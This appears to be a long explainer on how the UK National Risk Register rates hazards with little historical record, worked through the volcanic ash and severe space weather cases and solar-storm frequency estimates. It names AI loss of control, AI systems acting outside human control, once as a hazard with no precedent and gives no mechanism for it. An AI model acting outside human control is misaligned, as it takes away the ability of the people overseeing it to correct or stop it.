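# How hazards with little historical record enter national risk registers, and what this suggests for AI loss of control

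## National risk registers and how they rate hazards

A national risk register is a list of the emergencies that a government considers serious enough to plan for at national level. Each entry describes what might happen and gives an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Officials use the list to compare very different emergencies, such as a river flood and a cyber attack on a bank, and to decide which stockpiles, response teams and training exercises the country needs.

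The United Kingdom has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The latest edition appeared on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register includes terrorist attacks, pandemics, heatwaves and a national power cut.

The UK government writes its *National Risk Register* (2025) mainly for people who prepare for emergencies as part of their work. The register lists its intended readers as emergency planners, charities that help in disasters, businesses (especially those that run power, water and other critical infrastructure) and academics who can dispute the figures. Households get separate advice on a government website. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* explains that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires front-line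 responders, such as councils and the emergency services, to assess the risk of emergencies. In England those responders meet in 38 local resilience forums, which have access to the national assessment and write registers for their own areas.

Because no register could cover every risk, UK officials choose risks that represent the wider range, then plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. Emergency shelter, for example, works in much the same way whether people have fled a flood or a chemical leak. A proposed risk therefore has a stronger case for inclusion if it would have a kind of consequence that the existing entries do not cover.

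### The public register and the classified assessment

The NRR is based on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that circulates within government and among the local forums. The first NSRA extended an older classified document, the National Risk Assessment, to cover overseas events and a 20-year horizon, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The current NSRA covers at most the next five years.

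The NRR is the public version of the NSRA. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to share the NSRA's structure, content and method, under a policy of being "transparent by default". Officials still withhold some material for national security or commercial reasons. They also group the most sensitive risks and plot only each group's average, so the chart position for cyber attacks on infrastructure is the mean of several separate scores. Since the 2025 edition, departments have updated risks one by one as evidence changes, instead of reassessing them all at once.

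Other governments, including those of the Netherlands and Switzerland, also run national risk assessments, but the UK's is probably the easiest to study. Its successive editions show what entered the list and when, and the recent ones print the scoring scales. The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 has also released internal guidance, normally unpublished, on how departments propose and assess risks. That guidance is undated and was written when all risks had a two-year horizon, so some details may have changed. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on resilience policy, mentions a review of the NSRA method that will take effect from 2027.

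### From proposal to scenario

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the UK government, runs the process. To decide which risks belong in the NSRA, officials first consult experts in other departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the scientific community and industry. A department or agency that wants to add a risk writes a rationale and cites its sources. The guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists examples of suitable evidence: lessons from an emergency or exercise, at home or abroad; new research or data; or a change in the country's vulnerability, such as an attacker gaining a new capability.

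A cross-government steering group then considers whether the proposed scenario has consequences that no listed risk captures, whether it is much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect planning. To be added, the scenario must also amount to a civil emergency under the 2004 Act or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and its impact must be large enough to be a major challenge for responders. There should generally be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. For a deliberate attack, the test is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable.

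Proposed risks that don't qualify for the register go onto a list of "risks under review", which officials look at again later. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document, a risk may be put on this list because its impact is too small to require central government's attention, its likelihood is below the threshold, a more likely risk already covers it, or there is too little evidence to assess it. The last reason can keep a hazard with little historical record off the register even if no one has judged it unlikely.

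Every risk on the list has an owner, normally the *lead government department*, which deals with the subject day to day. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, for example, owns the risk of a national power outage. The owner writes the assessment and is responsible for planning, response and recovery. The Covid-19 Inquiry argued that emergencies affecting the whole system need firmer direction from the centre of government. The UK government (2025) agreed in an update on its response, and the Cabinet Office now co-leads on each of those risks. The government kept the lead department model because departments have the expertise and the working relationships with their sectors. A hazard that falls between departments presumably starts at a disadvantage, because somebody has to propose it and then keep its assessment up to date.

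The owner then writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It is meant for planning, not for predicting what will probably happen. Under the older guidance, the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence reports, good datasets or historical precedent, and owners are encouraged to develop it with scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies. All departments write to the same standard so that nobody compares the mildest version of one risk with the worst version of another.

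This step matters a good deal because both scores apply to the scenario and are a poor guide to the hazard in general. If a department writes a harsher scenario, the impact score tends to rise and the likelihood score tends to fall.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

Likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario will occur at least once within the assessment window. This window is five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, and two years for malicious risks, because attackers' intentions and abilities can change quickly. Departments estimate non-malicious likelihoods from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, assessors judge the attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine them into a single percentage.

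A risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact, so it can score high on one and low on the other. The table shows both scales, with the thresholds from the UK government's 2025 risk register.

| Score | Likelihood within the window | Approximate yearly chance, for a five-year window | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | more than 1 in 18 | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds |
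| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 1 | under 0.2% | less than 1 in 2,500 | Minor | 1–8 | millions |

The register does not give yearly figures, so the ones here are converted from its likelihood bands. If the chance over five years is *P* and the chance is the same every year, the chance in any one year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/5). Malicious risks are assessed over two years instead of five, so the 1–5% band means about 0.5–2.5% a year for them, roughly two and a half times the yearly rate for a flood or storm in the same band.

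The likelihood scale is roughly logarithmic, with each band about five times as likely as the one below, so an estimate for a hazard with a short record can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still land in the right band or the one next to it. The lower bands describe events so rare that no modern dataset could contain many of them. When a department rates a risk at 0.2–1%, it expects the event once in 500 to 2,500 years. Even for a familiar hazard, that estimate comes largely from a model.

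The top band, by contrast, is very wide. It runs from 25%, which intelligence analysts would call "unlikely", to near certainty. The government's explanation is that everything in the NSRA is relatively unlikely.

For impact, departments score seven dimensions of harm from 0 to 5:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation and shelter
- behavioural effects, such as public outrage or changes in what people do
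- essential services, from transport and health care to water, energy and telecommunications
- economic damage
- environmental damage
- security, including the effect on police, armed forces, borders and the courts
- international effects, such as harm to the UK's relations with other countries

These scores combine into a single figure from 1 to 5. The 2025 method chapter gives no formula, though the 2026 guide indicates that the most severe consequences largely determine the result. Deaths and cost are only two of many indicators, so a risk that kills few people can still rate highly if it shuts down enough services. The 2026 edition seems to keep the same thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* quotes a new entry on a cyber attack against data centres, rated "moderate", which corresponds to up to 200 deaths and costs in the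 hundreds of millions of pounds.

Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors that could shift the result. On each risk's own page, lines extending from the plotted dot show how far the true position might lie from the estimate. The summary chart of all the risks omits these lines.

Panels of technical and scientific experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the assessment before it is final. Each panel has an independent chair. Their job is to add missing information, point out uncertainties and resolve inconsistencies between departments' impact scores. The present panels are recent, and by June 2025 the government had set up five and was preparing three more, according to its update to the Inquiry. The agreed assessment goes into the NSRA, and the Cabinet Office publishes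 the releasable part in the next edition of the NRR.

### River flooding as an example

Rivers flood somewhere in Britain in most years, but the NRR entry describes a much worse flood. In the Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, the web version of the entry, two weeks of rain, possibly combined with melting snow, cause a flood at night in a large urban area. Water overtops the flood defences and may breach them. People die, and a large number have to leave their homes, many needing help. Electricity and telephone services fail for days or weeks.

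The entry also describes a milder and a harsher variation of the planning scenario. In the milder one, fewer defences fail and the damage is more local. In the harsher one, heavy rain floods the streets directly because the ground is already saturated.

Once the scenario is settled, the assessors estimate the chance of a flood that severe in the next five years. They put it at 1–5%, which gives a likelihood score of 3 and corresponds to a yearly chance of between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. For impact, they assess each indicator separately: how many people would die, how many would need evacuation and shelter, how long power and water would be off, and what the damage would cost. The overall impact score is 4, "significant". The published entry includes neither a death toll nor scores for the separate dimensions, so readers cannot tell whether deaths, cost or lost services led to that score.

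The UK government's 2026 chart puts river flooding in the same square as heatwaves, disruption to the gas supply and "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". Scoring them on the same chart is useful to planners, but the evidence for flooding is very different from the evidence for nuclear miscalculation. Flood forecasters have long records of river levels, whereas there are no data on accidental nuclear wars.

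### What a missing record can mean

The method above applies to *acute* risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response. *Chronic* risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Since 2023 the NRR has covered only acute risks. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence.

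"Little historical record" can describe three different situations, each of which causes trouble at a different point in the procedure.

Some hazards, such as nuclear miscalculation, have never happened. AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, has not happened either, at least on the scale of a national disaster. For these hazards, the department has no past events to count and must also imagine the scenario. It may still be able to reason from related hazards. A pandemic caused by an as-yet unknown pathogen has by definition not occurred, but earlier pandemics have, and the 2026 register rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. Evidence can also come from other countries. The 2026 assessment of a national power outage draws on the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025.

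Other hazards have occurred, but before the infrastructure they now threaten existed. The standard example is severe space weather, the disturbance that eruptions on the Sun cause in the Earth's magnetic field and upper atmosphere. When the great storm of 1859 struck, the main electrical network was the telegraph. Scientists have some evidence of how often such storms occur, but it is much harder to establish what one would do to a modern power grid or to satellites, so the impact score is less reliable than the likelihood score.

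Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, is already causing harm, and there is plenty of data on it. The UK government's 2023 edition estimated that it causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. The UK figure is several times the table's threshold for a catastrophic number of deaths. But the likelihood score is the chance that an event will occur within five years, and it is hard to say what the event would be when the harm accumulates every day.

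## Getting a hazard considered: volcanic ash and severe space weather

Somebody has to propose a hazard before a department can score it. Proposals often follow a *trigger*, an event or finding that prompts officials to consider a hazard they had not listed. The trigger need not be an instance of that hazard. For example, the UK added severe space weather to its assessment after a volcano erupted in Iceland.

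The eruption of the volcano Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010 was fairly small, but it coincided with north-westerly winds and high pressure. Authorities closed the airspace over much of the UK and northern Europe for six days, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012). Smith, Brown and colleagues (2010), in a report for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, counted more than 100,000 grounded flights and 5 million stranded people around the world.

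The lack of a plan made the disruption worse. In the Commons debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), the Labour MP Andrew Miller recalls that the only guidance was to avoid the ash, so planes stayed on the ground while engineers worked out how much ash they could safely fly through. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later called the physics behind the rule "nonsensical". He explains in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) that engine damage depends on how long the engine flies through a given concentration of ash, but the regulation took into account only whether ash was present and how dense it was. Engineers also had very little test data, because aircraft engines cost millions and few people were willing to risk one in an ash test. By the time another Icelandic volcano erupted in May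 2011, regulators had more specific rules, and the disruption was brief.

### The entry that officials removed in 2009

Volcanic ash was a known hazard, and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was already running one of the world's nine advisory centres for it. In July 2010 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which Miller chaired, opened an inquiry into why the government had still been unprepared. It reported in March 2011.

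UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) reports the committee's finding that, despite warnings from earth scientists, officials dropped the risk of natural disasters disrupting aviation from the National Risk Assessment (NRA) in 2009. Some version of the risk had therefore been in the NRA, the classified document then behind the register, until about a year before the eruption. The same source puts the cost of the 2010 ash emergency to the UK economy at hundreds of millions of pounds.

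Nobody has publicly explained the decision. *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'* (Smulian, 2011) reports that the committee received no explanation and suspected a breakdown in communication between earth scientists and government. Six months after the report, Miller still had not found anyone who would admit responsibility. SASIG (2010), an aviation group for local councils, reported that Lord Adonis, transport secretary during the eruption, had told the committee to ask the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Miller also thought the regulator should have brought the science together and advised the Cabinet Office. Geologists, forecasters and the aviation regulator each knew part of the problem, but apparently nobody had combined what they knew.

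Beddington remembers it differently. He told the Lords committee that when he became chief scientific adviser, "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanos in Iceland", even though one erupts there about every four years. Both accounts could be right. The entry that officials deleted covered natural disruption to aviation in general, and they may never have worked out what an Icelandic ash cloud would do. If so, they would not have seen deleting it as a decision about volcanoes. CSaP's *Science in Emergencies* (2011), a report of a lecture by Miller, says that volcanic ash was removed, but that is probably shorthand. The committee that investigated within two years is a better source on what happened in 2009 than Beddington, who was speaking a decade later. He also described his office's role in the assessment as "really very minor" when he started, so he may not have known about the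 entry.

Secrecy probably made the mistake harder to catch. The NRA was classified, so outside experts had no routine way of finding out that a risk they had warned about had been dropped. Miller was certain that earth scientists would have gone to the minister if they had seen the entry disappear.

### Two volcanic hazards instead of one

After the 2010 eruption, officials consulted geologists and meteorologists about the danger from volcanoes in Iceland and elsewhere. The 2012 register then added explosive eruptions that emit mainly ash, like the one in 2010, and effusive eruptions, in which runny lava reaches the surface and can release large volumes of gas for months or years.

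The effusive scenario is based on the Laki eruption of 1783–84. Lava broke out along 17 kilometres of fissures in Iceland and released sulphur dioxide, chlorine and fluorine over several months. Visible pollution spread across Britain and northern Europe, where historians and geologists think it caused crop failures and thousands of deaths. At least a fifth of Iceland's population died of famine and disease. In a similar eruption today, sulphur dioxide could reach toxic concentrations at the altitude where airliners fly. The Cabinet Office expected such an eruption to cause much larger and longer airspace closures than those of 2010.

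Officials judged an effusive eruption slightly less likely than an explosive one, but they put only the effusive kind among the register's highest priorities, alongside pandemic influenza, coastal flooding and catastrophic terrorist attacks. Within two years of an ash cloud, the government's main volcanic concern was a gas cloud of a kind Britain had last experienced in the eighteenth century. The eruption had led officials to consider a hazard different from the one they had just experienced, even before they considered severe space weather.

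### From the ash cloud to the Sun

The reviews after the eruption concluded that the harm would have been much smaller if the risk assessment had used what scientists already knew. This raised the question of whether there was credible scientific evidence that other natural hazards, which nobody had assessed, could cause severe disruption. Space weather quickly emerged as one, according to *Development of space weather reasonable worst-case scenarios* (Hapgood, Angling and colleagues, 2021).

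No solar storm had recently struck Britain. The most recent storm that the 2012 register describes, in 2003, interrupted satellites and disabled a GPS support system for aircraft for about a day. The best-known modern storm, in 1989, tripped the safety systems of Quebec's electricity network and left the province without power for nine hours.

Officials moved quickly once the question had come up. They began discussing space weather in May 2010, a month after the eruption, according to *Recent Space Weather Activities and Plans in the UK* (Hapgood, 2012), a set of slides by a space scientist who was advising the government. An expert group formed in November. The NRA still didn't include space weather in March 2011, when The Independent covered the committee's report in *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*, but officials had repeatedly told the MPs to expect it in that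 year's NRA. They added it in 2011, and it appeared in the public register in January 2012.

Severe space weather entered the classified National Risk Assessment (NRA) in 2011 and the public National Risk Register in 2012, which is why sources disagree about the date. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) and *UK scientists help plan for the effects of solar storms on Earth*, by the national research funding agency UKRI, both say it has been on the register since 2011. The magazine ROOM (2015) gives 2012. The register had no 2011 edition. The 2012 edition describes itself as the second revision since 2008, following the first in 2010, and its charts summarise the 2011 NRA.

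### The expert group

The Space Environment Impacts Expert Group began work before severe space weather was on any list of risks. The government needed a reasonable worst-case scenario for the assessment, and officials could not write one by themselves. Mike Hapgood, of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, chaired the group. Its other members came from bodies such as the Met Office, the British Antarctic Survey, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Civil Aviation Authority, according to *Sunshine friend or foe*, an article by Chambers for a civil service magazine. The group met a couple of times a year and advised the Cabinet Office, the Government Office for Science and National Grid, which runs the electricity transmission network.

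The group wrote a scenario for each kind of infrastructure, such as the power grid, satellites or aviation. For each, it picked the physical conditions that do the damage. For the grid, these were large, rapid changes in the Earth's magnetic field, which drive electric currents through long power lines. The group then gave the worst plausible value for each condition, the area it might affect, how long it might last, the published source for the value and the group's opinion of how good the evidence was. It agreed this format with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that led the national assessment.

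This division of labour was sensible because space scientists can't say which transformers would fail, and grid operators need scientists to describe the storm before they can work that out. Officials could take a short document on the conditions that matter to each industry and ask operators what would happen to their equipment. Hapgood and colleagues published the first set of these conditions in 2012 and revised it in 2016 and 2020 as new evidence appeared.

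The first register entry was much simpler. Its worst case was a repeat of the Carrington Event, the great storm of 1859, with the caveat that "space weather science is a relatively young field" and that significant work remained. The Cabinet Office was therefore willing to list the hazard before anyone had established how it would affect the country.

### Why officials were receptive

The Eyjafjallajökull ash cloud was expensive, and it embarrassed officials because they had dropped a risk that earth scientists had warned about. A parliamentary committee was asking them in public why they had done so. Officials would therefore have found it hard to turn away another neglected natural hazard with good evidence behind it. If the eruption had completely surprised scientists, officials might have concluded only that some disasters are unforeseeable.

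Hapgood's slides mention policymakers' "strong emphasis" on scientific evidence, preferably peer-reviewed, and space scientists already had a literature to offer. The foreword to a later Royal Academy of Engineering study, *Extreme space weather*, says that the government benefited from the country's scientific expertise and several earlier studies when it identified the hazard. National Grid had been working on the problem since the Quebec blackout, so officials could also consult engineers who already took it seriously.

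The scientists also had organisations that could speak for them. The Royal Astronomical Society (2010) sent the Commons inquiry a submission on solar storms and left volcanic ash to the British Geophysical Association (2010), its joint body with the Geological Society. Solar scientists were therefore already working alongside the volcano experts who were in demand. The association asked for a continuing relationship with government instead of one "triggered by emergencies". It also argued that scientists should give advice in a form officials can use, such as probabilities or clear thresholds for closing airspace. The expert group's scenarios gave officials similarly usable advice on space weather.

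Beddington was also pushing from inside government. His successor, Sir Mark Walport, told the Lords that Beddington had identified space weather as a major risk. Beddington said that he "started to make fusses as various emergencies occurred", and that by the end of his five years he was working closely with the officials who ran the assessment. The Commons committee noted that his work on space weather had begun at almost the same time as its inquiry, so the MPs can't take much credit for starting it.

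The spread of vulnerable technology was a reason to list solar storms despite the most obvious objection, that past ones had done little harm. Storms in 1921 and 1960 disrupted radio and railway signals, and the 2012 register calls the effects of storms in the early and middle twentieth century "relatively benign", but adds that vulnerable technology had since spread into most aspects of modern life. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Commons Defence Committee, made the same point to a newspaper after the listing (*Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK*, 2012).

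The solar cycle also gave officials a reason not to delay. Solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and storms are more common near the peak. The Royal Astronomical Society expected the next peak between 2012 and 2014, and the register gave May 2013. London was due to host the Olympics in the summer of 2012. Miller told MPs that it would be embarrassing if broadcasts failed as the 100 metres began, and Lord Willetts, a minister at the time, later recalled space weather as one of the high risks to the Games. However, these sources contain no statement that the solar cycle decided the listing.

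### Foresight or hindsight

EPC Resilience's *Here comes the sun*, a blog post for emergency planners, gives a more favourable account. It calls the listing a great example of horizon scanning, the systematic search for risks that have not yet caused trouble. The post says that Britain had not suffered a really damaging solar storm, and that planners used records from 1859 to estimate what the same storm would do to a country that depends on electricity.

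This is a fair description of the analysis, but it doesn't explain why the analysis happened in 2010. By then, the records of the 1859 storm were 151 years old, and the Quebec blackout had happened 21 years earlier. The government already did its confidential assessment every year but had not included space weather. The horizon scanning of the time had also failed to keep aviation disruption on the list. According to Miller, Beddington had not been much involved in it.

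The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010), the edition before volcanic ash and severe space weather were added, hints at how officials had been treating events without a precedent. It mentions that terrorists might use a nuclear device, says there is "no historical precedent" for this and leaves it out of the attacks shown on its chart. The 2012 edition lists the possibility of a working nuclear device under catastrophic terrorist attacks, one of the highest-priority risks. Secrecy may have contributed to the earlier omission, so the change is only limited evidence, but it does not suggest that officials in 2010 were eager to find hazards with no record.

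The case for the eruption as the trigger is stronger. Talks on space weather began within weeks of it. By September 2010 the Commons committee was taking evidence on ash and solar storms in the same inquiry, and volcanic eruptions and space weather were the main additions to the 2012 register. Hapgood's 2012 slides give the May 2010 date but don't mention the volcano, so the explicit causal claim comes from the 2021 paper, written a decade after the events. Its authors include members of the expert group and aren't neutral, but they would have had more reason to credit their own foresight than the eruption.

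The two accounts are reasonably compatible if the eruption explains the timing and horizon scanning is what officials did next. Space weather would probably have reached the assessment even without the eruption, because Beddington was interested, the solar peak was coming, and in 2011 the British and American governments committed to working together on it. But it might have taken several more years, and the peak could have passed first.

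### What advocates can learn from the sequence

An event can lead the government to consider a different hazard if the people pressing for that hazard are already organised. The first talks on space weather came only about a month after the ash cloud, and the committee's deadline for written evidence was in mid-September. Nobody can build a research field or a reputation with officials in that time, and a group that starts looking for evidence after the event will probably be too late.

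The earth scientists had warned the government about the ash hazard, but officials still removed the relevant entry. By November 2010 the space scientists had a standing group that officials consulted while writing the assessment, which the earth scientists had lacked in 2009. The space scientists also had an ally in the chief scientific adviser. Advocates of another hazard could prepare in advance by writing a short summary of the published evidence, drafting a scenario that covers the services officials already plan for, and listing experts who are willing to advise.

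We can't tell from one success how often advocacy works. The 2011 NRA contained some 80 scenario types, and officials kept about 40 more on a reserve list, some of which may also have had able advocates. Space weather was also a close match for the reviews' search for neglected natural hazards. It had a scientific literature and, like the ash cloud, could ground aircraft. Even well-organised advocates of a man-made hazard would have needed to persuade officials to broaden the search.

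## Rating likelihood from a short record: the solar storm figures

Once officials had agreed to assess severe space weather, they needed to estimate how likely it was. The register's worst case is a storm about as strong as the Carrington event of 1859. But the standard index of storm strength goes back only to 1957, and no storm since then has matched the one in 1859. So researchers have estimated how often the largest storms occur mostly by counting smaller ones.

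### The storms on record

The event is named after Richard Carrington, a British astronomer who saw a huge flare on the Sun on 1 September 1859. A coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun, reached Earth about 17.6 hours later. Telegraph operators reported electric shocks and small fires, and people saw aurora in the tropics. Jeffrey Love writes in *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events* that the only complete magnetic record of the storm comes from the Colaba observatory in India, where observers read the instruments by eye.

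Scientists usually compare storms by the *Dst index*, which measures, in nanoteslas (nT), how far a storm weakens the Earth's magnetic field at four observatories at low latitudes. A more negative value means a stronger storm. The storm of March 1989, which blacked out Quebec and damaged two transformers in Britain, reached −589 nT, the lowest value since the index began. The storm of October 2003, which cut off power in the Swedish city of Malmö for an hour, reached −383 nT. The storm of May 2024 reached −412 nT, according to *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024), but did not damage the British grid.

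The 1859 storm was clearly stronger than any of these, but nobody knows exactly by how much. *Extreme solar events*, a 2022 review by Cliver and colleagues, lists estimates from −625 to −1,760 nT. A recent estimate based on the Colaba readings is −949 ± 30 nT.

### Extrapolating from smaller storms

The best-known frequency estimate comes from Pete Riley (2012), in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events*. Riley took the modern storms stronger than −100 nT and worked out how many exceeded each level of intensity. The numbers roughly followed a power law:

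N(x) = C · x^(−α)

Here N(x) is the number of storms per year stronger than x, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means that storms become rare faster as their size increases. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Riley extended this line past the strongest modern storm to −850 nT, a common estimate for the 1859 storm, to find λ, the yearly rate of storms stronger than that. If storms occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). For ten years, this came to about 12%.

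In a talk with the same title, Riley (2014) listed three assumptions behind the result: that storms are independent of each other, that their average rate stays roughly constant, and that the power law holds up to at least the strength of the Carrington event of 1859. The modern record contains no storms between −589 and −850 nT, so it can't be used to test the last assumption. The result also depends on how strong the Carrington event was. For a threshold of −1,700 nT, close to the highest estimate, Riley's figure falls to about 1.5%.

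Riley's figures for the speed of coronal mass ejections show how badly an extrapolation can go wrong. A line fitted to ejections in general implied an 85% chance per decade of one faster than 5,000 kilometres per second. When Riley fitted only those faster than 2,000 kilometres per second, the estimate fell to 12%. The frequency of ejections falls much more steeply with speed among very fast ones than among slower ones, so the abundant data on slower ejections had made the first estimate too high.

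Other researchers suspected the same problem in the storm data. *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (2018) criticises Riley's paper for omitting confidence intervals and for fitting straight lines to curved distributions, which overestimates the risk of extremes. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (2012), a separate estimate of how often such storms occur, also found that the points curved on logarithmic scales. The researchers still extrapolated with a power law because they thought the largest storms would follow one.

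### Later estimates

Riley returned to the question with Love in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017), which fitted both a power law and a lognormal distribution. The power law gave a 10.3% chance of a Carrington-scale storm per decade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9–18.7%. The lognormal, whose tail falls away faster, gave 3.0%, with an interval of 0.6–9.0%.

The estimated frequency of extreme storms depends even on the method used to fit the curve. Love and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*, fitted a lognormal distribution to storms since 1957 in two ways. Maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed data most probable, gave an estimate of 1.13 Carrington-scale storms per century, or one every 88 years. Weighted least squares, which minimises the distance between the curve and the data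 points, gave one every 278 years.

Another approach, extreme value theory, uses only the largest events, so the many weak ones can't distort the result. *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) uses it to estimate that the strongest storm in a typical century would reach only −542 nT, weaker than the Quebec storm. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares* (Elvidge and Angling, 2016) applies it to X-ray flares and finds that one like Carrington's should occur about once in 100 years, or once in 30 at worst. However, a large flare doesn't always produce a large magnetic storm.

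The lowest estimate comes from *Updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one*, a post by an analyst at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The analyst called Riley's figure "an unrepresentative extrapolation from history" and first put the chance at 0.33% per decade, with an interval of 0.0–4.0%. In an update, the analyst widened the interval to 0.0–11.6%.

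Evidence from older storms makes the lowest figures hard to accept. Cliver and colleagues cite a thin-tailed model in which a storm of −845 nT occurs once in a thousand years, but note that storms have probably exceeded that level three times in about 160 years: in 1859, in February 1872 (about −1,000 nT) and in May 1921 (−907 ± 132 nT). *Temporal and Spatial Evolutions of a Large Sunspot Group* (2019) supports this with evidence that the aurora came closer to the equator in 1872 and 1921 than in 1859. If the true rate were 0.33% per decade, the chance of three such storms in 160 years would be roughly 1 in 40,000.

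Three storms in 160 years is an average of one every 53 years, which is more frequent than Riley's estimate. With so few storms, the usual 95% interval for the underlying rate is wide, from one storm in about 260 years to one in about 18. Counting from 1859 also raises the calculated rate, because the period was chosen to begin with a storm.

### Old aurora reports, tree rings and ice

To go back further, researchers use proxies, which are indirect traces of past storms. In strong storms the aurora moves towards the equator, so an old diary that describes an aurora overhead can give a rough idea of the storm's strength. Cliver and colleagues used a formula that other researchers had derived from 423 storms between 1983 and 1991:

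Dst = −2,200 · cos⁶(L) + 12

L is the lowest magnetic latitude at which people saw the aurora directly overhead. For the 1859 storm, L was about 25°, so the formula gives −1,200 nT. The reviewers used this method to add storms in 1582, 1730 and 1770 to the list. But the formula is based on 423 storms that were all weaker than −350 nT, so this is also an extrapolation. For the 1909 storm, the formula gives −830 nT, while the estimate from magnetic instruments is −595 nT. Early witnesses could also have mistaken a forest fire or a comet for an aurora. The reviewers call the results "suggestive rather than definitive".

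Tree rings go back much further, but they record radiation storms, bursts of fast particles from the Sun. When these particles hit the atmosphere, they release neutrons, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Trees absorb the carbon as carbon dioxide, and scientists can date each ring to a single year. In 2012, researchers found a sharp rise in carbon-14 between 774 and 775 AD in two Japanese cedars. Others then found the same rise in trees around the world, and matching traces of beryllium and chlorine in polar ice. The review counts five confirmed events of this kind in roughly the last 10,000 years.

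The solar radiation storm of 774 was dozens of times stronger than that of February 1956, the strongest that ground instruments have recorded. But there is no evidence that a severe magnetic storm accompanied the one in 774, and ice cores contain no clear trace of radiation from 1859, the year of the Carrington magnetic storm. We therefore can't use tree rings to estimate how often magnetic storms of that scale occur. *Solar extreme events* (2015) argues that proxy records point to fewer extreme radiation storms than a simple power law predicts. This doesn't contradict the evidence of frequent magnetic storms, because radiation storms and magnetic storms are different phenomena.

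Proxies can also be wrong. Scientists once used nitrates in ice cores to identify past radiation storms, and Riley relied on them for one of the 2012 estimates. Later work found that method flawed. Researchers also listed a beryllium spike from around 1460 as a possible solar event, but a volcanic eruption in 1458 probably caused it.

### From a return period to a likelihood band

Choosing a figure from such varied results takes expert judgement. For its 2013 study, the Royal Academy of Engineering convened scientists and engineers, who concluded that one Carrington-scale storm in 100 to 200 years was a reasonable estimate but warned that the statistics were poor. They also quoted the view that such a storm has about a 50% chance of occurring within 50 years and 95% within 250. Those odds imply a return period of about 80 years, which is close to Riley's figure and shorter than the academy's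 own range. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026), the latest from the UK expert group, gives a 3–12% chance per decade.

The register needs the chance over five years. If a storm has a return period of T years, the chance of one in any given year is 1/T, and the chance of a year without one is 1 − 1/T. The chance of five such years in a row is (1 − 1/T)^5. The chance of at least one storm in five years is therefore:

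P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^5

For T = 100, the five-year chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. For T = 200, it is 2.5%. A 12% chance per decade converts to 1 − √0.88, or 6.2%, over five years. The table shows the main estimates converted in the same way.

| Source | Published estimate | Chance in five years | 95% interval in five years | Register band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% per decade | 6.2% | not reported | 5–25% |
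| Love and colleagues, maximum likelihood | 1.13 per century | 5.5% | 2–11% | 5–25% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% per decade | 5.3% | 0.5–9.8% | 5–25% |
| Royal Academy of Engineering, upper figure | 1 in 100 years | 4.9% | not reported | 1–5% |
| Royal Academy of Engineering, lower figure | 1 in 200 years | 2.5% | not reported | 1–5% |
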